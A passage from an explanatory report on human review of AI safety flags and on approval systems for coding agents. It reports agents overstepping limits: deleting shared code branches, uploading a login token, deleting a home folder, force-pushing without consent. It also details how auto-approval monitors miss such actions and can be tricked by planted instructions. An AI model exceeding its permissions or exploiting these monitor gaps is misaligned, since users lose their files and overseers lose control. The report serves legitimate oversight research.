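If reviewers made no mistakes, checking all 10,890 flagged outputs would have a total value of about 15,100, and the 2,000 most valuable reviews would provide at least 46% of that.

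### How the best order changes after release

The formula assumes that the service holds each output until the review is finished, which chat services rarely do. If a review after release can still prevent a share d of the loss, its value is:

value = d × pL − R

This value keeps rising with p, so the service should first review the outputs most likely to be violations. Suppose the invented service releases all 10,890 flagged outputs and reviews them later, when a review can still prevent a tenth of the loss. A review is then worth an average of 4 for outputs with scores above 0.9, 0 for those between 0.5 and 0.9, and −0.86 for those between 0.2 and 0.5.

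The right order after release is therefore nearly the reverse of the order before it. This makes sense of Anthropic's nightly grouping, which sends the accounts with the most high-priority flags to the safety team. Those conversations are already over, and the team is looking for accounts whose users will do more harm if nobody stops them.

Severity can matter more than probability in deciding which replies to review first. If help with a mass-casualty weapon has a loss of 100,000, as earlier, reviewing a released reply with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a violation is worth 9. Reviewing a reply that is certain to be an insult, with a loss of 5, is worth −0.5. Ranking by probability alone would put the insult first.

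The value of a review also depends on how soon it happens. If a review within an hour prevents half the loss and a review the next day prevents a tenth, reviewing a new reply with a 10% chance of being a violation is worth as much as reviewing a day-old one with a 50% chance. On social media, the remaining harm depends on how many more people will see the post. Facebook said in 2020 that it would rank posts for review by their severity, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break its rules, which correspond to L, d and p.

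Reviewing refusals afterwards is harder to justify on this basis. If a correction recovers a tenth of the cost of a wrongful refusal, it saves at most 0.5, less than the cost of the review. The main benefit is the labels these reviews provide for improving the classifier.

### Ranking by doubt or by score

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of ordering a review queue in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained toxicity classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments. To see how well the results held on less familiar text, they also tested the classifiers on comments from Civil Comments, a system that news sites used.

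In each test, simulated moderators could review only a fixed share of the comments, and the classifier decided the rest. Under one strategy, the moderators reviewed the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Under the other, they reviewed the comments the classifier was least certain about. For a single score p, these are the comments with scores closest to 0.5, where p(1 − p) is highest. The researchers tried both strategies with several kinds of classifier, including ensembles.

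They measured the accuracy of the whole system, counting the moderators' decisions as correct. They also measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. The two measures are closely connected. For example, if moderators review 1% of all comments and the classifier was wrong about 30% of those, their decisions raise overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

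Ranking comments for review by uncertainty consistently beat ranking them by toxicity score, and the choice of strategy made a large difference to how well the whole system performed. A comment with a very high toxicity score is usually toxic, so a moderator's review rarely changes the classifier's decision.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as accuracy treats them, the value formula also puts the most uncertain outputs first. In the invented service, one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Ranking by the uncertainty of the calibrated scores would therefore send reviewers first to the outputs that originally scored above 0.9, where a review is worth 1.5, instead of the middle range, where it is worth 3.5.

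Ranking this service's original scores by uncertainty would give a good result by accident. That rule puts scores nearest 0.5 first, and the classifier is so overconfident that an original score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.05. Recalibrating the scores without changing the ranking rule would put outputs with a real probability near 0.5 first, which would make the queue worse.

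The study also assumed that moderators were always right, and it measured decisions made before any harm occurred. The ranking that performed worse in this study may be better for items that users have already seen.

### When reviewers can't keep up

A fixed review band does not adjust to the number of reviewers working. If the invented service sends all 3,000 of its daily middle-range outputs to people who can review 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 every day. After a week, 7,000 items are waiting, and a new item at the end of the queue waits three and a half days. On a quiet day with extra staff, the same band could leave reviewers idle while outputs just outside it get no review.

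Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed an algorithm that adjusts as posts of different types arrive and the number of available reviewers varies. In their model, the algorithm decides whether to leave each post up, whether to add it to the review queue and which post the reviewers should see next. The initial decision to leave a post up or remove it applies while the post waits for review, so a mistake continues to do harm until a reviewer corrects it.

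The algorithm has to balance three sources of loss:

- It may misjudge whether posts of a certain type are usually harmful, because it learns only from the posts that people review.
- Even if it knows the average for a type, individual posts differ. Some harmful posts stay up and some harmless ones come down unless a person checks them.
- Sending more posts to review makes every post wait longer.

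In its simplest form, the algorithm multiplies the expected loss from deciding a post automatically by a constant, and adds the post to the queue only if the result is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. That expected loss is essentially the min[pL, (1 − p)B] in the value formula. With an illustrative constant of 100, the service would add outputs from the middle range to the queue until about 450 were waiting. It would stop at 250 for scores above 0.9 and at about 145 for scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

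The algorithm adjusts to the number of reviewers without anyone changing the thresholds. When reviewers go home, the queues grow, and the algorithm stops admitting posts of each type once the wait outweighs the benefit of another review. When more reviewers arrive, the queues shrink and it admits posts again. Reviewers take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can judge each type.

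A more elaborate version also learns how harmful each type of post is. It sends some posts to review because the better automatic decision is still uncertain, and gives them priority so that reviewers' decisions arrive quickly. Otherwise, a type that never reaches a reviewer could stay misclassified indefinitely.

Lykouris and Weng prove that the algorithm's average loss is close to the best achievable in their model. The proof covers changing staff numbers and delays caused by the algorithm itself, both of which earlier work on handing decisions to people had generally left out. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, in which someone could send thousands of borderline posts of one type to fill that type's queue and keep later posts of the same type from being reviewed.

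### How Meta combines scores from many classifiers

The methods so far assume that each item has one probability. Large services run many classifiers, often one for each kind of harm, as Anthropic does for Claude. The classifiers' scores are not directly comparable. If reviewers confirm 60% of the items that one classifier scores at 0.9 but only 20% of those that another does, a queue ranked by the original scores will give both groups the same priority.

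*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta ranked posts for human review. Meta used both trained classifiers and handwritten rules to find posts that might break its policies. Its system converted their scores to a common scale and combined them into a single ranking, giving more weight to the more reliable classifiers.

A classifier that recognises one kind of scam well becomes less reliable when scammers change their wording, and engineers regularly add new classifiers with no track record. Meta therefore updates the conversion with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and receives the result of only the option it chose. It has to divide its choices between options that have worked well and options it has little data on.

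A bandit algorithm chooses which posts to send to reviewers and learns from whether they find a violation. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 600 of 1,000 flags from an established classifier and 2 of 5 from a new one. The new classifier looks worse, but five reviews are too few to tell. The algorithm sends reviewers some more of the new classifier's flags, then raises or lowers that classifier's place in the ranking as the decisions come in. If the system always followed the current estimates, reviewers might never check enough of the new classifier's flags to measure its accuracy.

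Meta reported that the method improved its main measure of content moderation effectiveness by 13%. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it comes from a system in use, although the measure is Meta's own. The gain came from social media, where posts can gather views while they wait for review. An AI company whose reviewers mostly read finished private conversations might gain more or less, depending on how much harm those reviewers can still prevent.

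## When an AI agent's action needs a person's approval

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending data to a website. These actions can do harm as soon as they run, whereas a chatbot's reply usually does harm only if someone acts on it. Anthropic keeps a log of harmful agent actions among its own staff. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

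Review before release is more practical for agents than for chatbots. The person who set the task is often at the keyboard and knows what they wanted, so the agent can ask them before it acts. But a long task can involve hundreds of actions, and the work stops at every question until someone answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval.

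### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of actions. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

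This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Claude Code users seem to read some questions closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

Even an attentive user can't judge some actions from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do,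 with some reports involving both.

Many users turn off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off, according to Anthropic's August article. In July, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement that Willison quoted, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to their computers without automatic review. The model had mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one.

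Even people who check an agent's code may not check its actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026).

Inattention also raises the level of risk at which asking for approval is worthwhile. Under the earlier cost rule, a perfect reviewer was worth consulting when the chance of a violation was above 1%. At the same costs, a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions is worth consulting only when that chance is above about 7%. Asking about every routine command therefore wastes the user's time and makes them less likely to notice a dangerous one.

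### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of these questions with a classifier. Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans in August. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

When Claude proposes an action, the system works through these steps:

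1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or their organisation has written. A rule can forbid an action, allow it or require a question to the user. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let any program run.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder without further checks, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.
3. The classifier examines everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
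4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage looks at the same information and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. Approved actions run. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The two stages form a cascade like those for chat replies. In most sessions the classifier now scores each action on a severity scale instead of writing an explanation, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

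The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has proposed. It does not read Claude's explanations, which might lead it to classify a risky action as safe. It also does not read the files and web pages Claude has opened, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. A separate probe scans that material and warns Claude if it looks like an attack. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. If Claude proposes cancelling "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a list or made it up.

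In Anthropic's tests, adding Claude's messages and the results of its actions to the classifier's input made the classifier worse at catching cases where Claude exceeded its instructions. When the classifier saw only the actions, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

By default, auto mode allows Claude to install software the project already lists as required. It blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough. For a few actions, such as sending private code or passwords to outsiders, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

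Users can also keep some decisions for themselves. For example, a rule can require Claude Code to ask before it publishes any code, and the classifier can't answer on the user's behalf.

### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic published error rates for three test sets in March:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
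| Real actions that exceeded instructions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives but also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for everyday use, but it comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to force-push.

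Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often less obvious.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, used requests that made the user's aim clear but not how far Claude's permission extended. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier does not check. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did check. The test covered an early version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and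 a newer model.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could make auto mode look safer.

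### What these rates mean over 200 actions

Suppose a session contains 200 harmless actions that all reach the classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, auto mode would block 0.8 of them on average, with a 55% chance of blocking at least one. The first stage alone would block 17 on average. Under manual approval, the user would have to answer 200 approval prompts.

Most needless blocks do not interrupt the user, because Claude finds another way. In practice, the errors cluster, so runs of three are more common than the rate of about 1 session in 80,000 expected if errors were independent. If a classifier has no record that a company's server is trusted, for example, it may block every attempt to use that server, which will soon interrupt the user.

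The effect of misses depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure). In 1,000 sessions of 200 actions, there would be 200 dangerous ones. The published miss rates would let through the following numbers:

| Who approves, and in which test | Miss rate | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paid testers, clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | 173 |
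| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% | 22 |
| Auto mode, real actions that exceeded instructions | 17% | 34 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 81% | 162 |

Only the first two rows directly compare people with auto mode. People might also do badly on the ambiguous requests, or a user who knew what they had meant might do much better than the classifier.

At the 17% miss rate, a dangerous action would get through in about 1 session in 29, or about 1 in 2,900 if dangerous actions were 100 times rarer. Even a low rate per session can be unacceptable when one mistake could destroy a company's database. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

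As with flagged chat replies, most blocks would be mistakes. Over the 1,000 sessions, auto mode would stop 166 dangerous actions and about 800 harmless ones. Users who saw mostly mistaken blocks might switch it off, even though it was stopping 83% of the dangerous actions.

### How Codex's automatic review differs

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Actions within those limits run without review, and a second AI agent decides whether to approve any that would exceed them.

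Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example based on 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer method in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have required asking the user 720 times.

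The denial rate was 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so any comparison with Anthropic's 0.4% depends on which actions each company counts.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads Codex's visible messages and the results of Codex's actions, and can look up missing facts, such as where the name "job abc123" came from. But this also exposes it to misleading text, and OpenAI's testers found ways to trick it into approving commands. Codex stops its current work after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

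On artificial tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The detection rate for attacks falls to 90.2% when the test includes other harms, such as deleting or altering data. The company says many of the additional attacks it missed were not serious enough to block.

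Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test Claude models in auto mode and GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference apparently came from the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude even without auto mode. Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may be out of date.

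### What a user's answer is worth as a label

A user's approval lets an action run, and choosing "don't ask again" makes that approval a standing rule. An approval can also affect later decisions in the same session. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated permission for one action as permission for a similar one.

Both companies have used people's answers to test their systems. Anthropic built its set of 52 dangerous actions from those that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed. OpenAI measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had approved, and reported 99.1%. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions that users approve, but if a user approved something dangerous by mistake, a correct denial would lower the figure.

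A hurried approval is very weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of safe actions and, like the paid testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the action was dangerous falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120. If a careful reviewer approved just 10% of dangerous actions, the chance would fall to about 1 in 9,700.

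Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Engineers who stored every approval as a "safe" label would record many of those clicks as safety judgments.

Refusals are more informative, but they are not reliable labels either. With the same figures, about 1 in 220 refused actions is dangerous, because users also refuse actions that are merely unnecessary or not what they wanted. Someone still has to examine each refusal before using it as an example of a dangerous action.

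## How reliable reviewers' decisions are

Review labels count as correct answers in training and testing, but reviewers make mistakes, and sometimes they disagree because the policy does not settle the case.

### What a reviewer sees and can decide

OpenAI gives its reviewers the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, but it limits their access to user data and requires them to work in secure systems. In its description, OpenAI does not say whether reviewers see the classifier's score or an explanation, though some systems could supply both. Claude's self-assessment, for example, includes a priority rating and a one-sentence explanation.

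OpenAI's staff can dismiss a flag, ban the account, or ban the user's other accounts too. OpenAI also has milder options, such as preventing a user from sharing a particular piece of content. If a case suggests serious harm outside the chat, staff investigate it in more detail, rating the risk against structured criteria and sometimes consulting mental health and behavioural experts. The investigation can lead to a report to the police. If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI can message the parent instead.

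A reviewer can judge whether a text breaks the policy mostly from the text itself, but may never learn the facts needed to judge whether its author is dangerous. A review label that records only "violation" is a judgment about the text.

### How often reviewers agree

Two reviewers who decided at random would still agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement:

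kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale.

Agreement on safety labels is usually moderate. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) had three people judge each item in their guard model's test set. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a reply was harmful. If half the items in a set are harmful, a kappa of 0.50 means two reviewers disagree on one item in four. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) had about ten crowdworkers judge whether each comment in a large set from Wikipedia contained a personal attack, and found an alpha of 0.45.

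Agreement between ordinary reviewers and specialists can be low too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on which of two replies was better about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the better reply is a vaguer task than applying a written policy, so trained moderators would probably agree more often with the people who wrote their rules.

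Accurate reviewers can have a low kappa when violations are rare. Suppose two people independently review the invented service's 10,890 daily flags, of which 900 are violations, and each is right 95% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of the flags. Because most flags are not violations, they would agree on 78% by chance, so kappa is only 0.56. A safety team that compares kappa across queues needs to know how common violations are in each.

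### Careless mistakes and real disagreement

Some review errors are careless mistakes, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong button. Another reviewer would probably catch these, and so would the same reviewer on another day. Reviewers can also disagree about what a policy covers, even when they all read carefully. One may think a policy against "instructions for poisoning" covers a student's question about how a plant toxin stops the heart, while another thinks it covers only doses and methods of delivery.

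Reviewers' attitudes can also produce consistent differences in their decisions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Adding more reviewers with the same attitudes would make such labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

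In other cases, reviewers lack information about the user. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police and banned the account, but the man later told a newspaper that he had been joking, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether he was serious, and rewording the policy would not help them find out.

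Operators can find out why review decisions differ by giving reviewers some of the same items again after a few weeks. If a reviewer's answer to the same item changes, that reviewer is inconsistent. If reviewers each repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, the cause is more likely to be the policy or the reviewers' attitudes. Training and shorter shifts may reduce inconsistency, but a gap in the policy needs a clearer rule.

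### How a 5% error rate spoils a third of the labels

Suppose the reviewers at the invented service wrongly uphold 5% of the 9,990 harmless flags and correctly uphold 95% of the 900 violations. They will label about 500 harmless outputs as violations, along with 855 real ones. About 37% of the "violation" labels are therefore wrong, even though the reviewers are right 95% of the time.

This happens because harmless items far outnumber violations in the queue, which is also why the classifier's precision is low. The labels for dismissed flags are much more accurate. Reviewers dismiss 9,491 harmless outputs and 45 violations, so only about 0.5% of "harmless" labels are wrong.

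A second review can remove many of the mistakes. It is cheapest to give a second person only the flags that the first person upheld, and to keep the "violation" label only if both agree. Another method has two people read everything and sends their disagreements to a third, who is often more senior. This last step is called adjudication. If all the reviewers have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, the daily results are:

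| Procedure | Reviews | Violations upheld | Harmless outputs upheld | Wrong "violation" labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 10,890 | 855 | 500 | 37% |
| Second reviewer for upheld flags | 12,245 | 812 | 25 | 3% |
| Two reviewers, with adjudication | 22,815 | 893 | 72 | 7% |

Rereading only the upheld flags adds about 12% to the work and removes most of the wrong labels, but it also loses 43 real violations. Adjudication keeps more violations but adds almost twice as much work. Operators who worry about missing violations might still prefer it.

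Both methods work less well when reviewers share a misreading. Suppose 250 of the 500 wrongly upheld outputs are harmless chemistry questions that every reviewer takes for violations. The second reviewer will uphold all 250, and about 24% of the final "violation" labels will be wrong instead of 3%. To find these errors, a subject expert, such as a chemist, has to check a sample of the cases on which reviewers agreed.

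### How a machine's verdict influences the reviewer

A classifier's score or explanation can draw a reviewer's attention to a passage they would have missed. It can also lead them to accept the classifier's mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

Even experienced radiologists can be much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong than when it is right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Moderators make different judgments, but they too look for rare problems among many normal cases and have little time for each.

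An explanation of an AI's output does not necessarily help a reviewer notice an error. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. They did better with the system's suggestions than without them. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept a suggestion whether or not it was correct.

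Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can reduce this reliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI system's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. One was to have them decide before they saw the advice. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them less.

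Asking reviewers to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's can also make them ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong.

Whether reviewers should see the classifier's score therefore depends on how the operator will use their judgments. Reviewers may make better decisions about what happens to a user if they see the score, but judgments made without it are more useful for measuring the classifier, because a label copied from the classifier will make it look accurate. An operator can get both by recording a reviewer's first judgment, then revealing the score and recording the final decision separately. Even then, reviewers know that something flagged the item, unless the queue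 also contains unflagged items.

A small amount of automation bias can make the labels much worse. If seeing the score led reviewers to uphold 10% of harmless flags instead of 5%, more than half of the invented service's "violation" labels would be wrong, even if the score also helped them catch 97% of violations.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

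The high-risk category includes certain uses in recruitment, credit and policing. It does not include ordinary chat moderation, so Article 14 does not generally govern an AI company's review of flagged conversations. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists individually.

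### What appeals reveal about errors

An appeal is a request by the person affected by a decision to have it reviewed again. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports how many accounts the company bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The table combines figures from that page and its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, which copied them from Anthropic's site.

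| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Less accurate bans or a more lenient appeals process could each produce this pattern.

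Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans it made in the first half of 2026, or 0.4%. The share that were wrong could be much higher, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The published figures don't allow a much narrower estimate.

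People may also fail to appeal because they expect no answer, don't know how or can easily use another service. Anthropic requires banned users to log in before reaching the appeal form. It also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful content, such as signing up from an unsupported country, so the figures cover much more than the work of safety reviewers.

Like user reports, appeals reveal very little about missed violations. They also reveal few wrongful refusals in chat, where rewording the question takes less time than an appeal. The person who hears an appeal may defer to the original decision if they can see it, just as reviewers defer to a machine.

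The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation. It also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. But companies count different things in these reports. OpenAI counts each action separately, even when several concern the same content, and classifies warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Dividing successful complaints by actions would therefore give a lower error rate than dividing them by pieces of content.

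Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and its figures include web addresses that an outside search provider blocked. An error rate for those services would not measure how often Anthropic wrongly bans Claude users. A random sample of decisions, reread by people who did not know the original outcome, would be better evidence of reliability than complaints or appeals.

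### The account OpenAI did not report to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence scenarios over several days (The Decoder, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*). Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's policy and whether to report it to the police. OpenAI banned the account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), but the company decided not to.

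According to the authorities, in February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that around two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to the Canadian government. From what OpenAI could see in June 2025, it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rule required. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm that represents victims and their families, OpenAI had also argued that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

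After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users failed to catch. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, so any later warning signs in that account reached no reviewer who knew about the first account.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule so that it can treat a threat as imminent without the user having mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rule if it discovered the account today. The same evidence would thus lead to the opposite decision, without any reviewer having misread the conversation.

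The letter says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work appears to have started before the attack. It does not mention rereading old cases under the new rule, which might have brought the banned account back to a reviewer's attention.

What happened inside OpenAI is still in dispute. In thirty complaints filed in September 2026, plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but its global affairs team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers judged the danger correctly and better review would not have changed the outcome. By OpenAI's account, the main failure was a rule that required too much evidence of a specific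 plan.

Outsiders do not have the records that could settle this. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (DW).

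The attack alone does not prove that the decision was unreasonable given the evidence available in June. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 accounts look equally alarming and one belongs to a future attacker. Reporting them all would expose 999 other people to police attention. It would still be justified if the harm police could prevent in the one real case were more than 999 times as bad as a needless report. Eight deaths might well meet that test, but only if the police could have acted on the warning.

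OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not said how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. One of its examples is a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027.

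## How review decisions are used to retrain the classifier

A reviewer's decision settles one case. To change how the classifier treats similar cases, engineers have to turn thousands of decisions into training data, train a new classifier and check that it is better than the old one before deploying it.

### From a decision to a training example

Preparation starts when the service sends an item to review, because some facts are hard to recover later. Besides the text and the reviewer's decision, the record needs:

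- the score, and the version of the classifier that gave it
- the version of the policy that the reviewer applied
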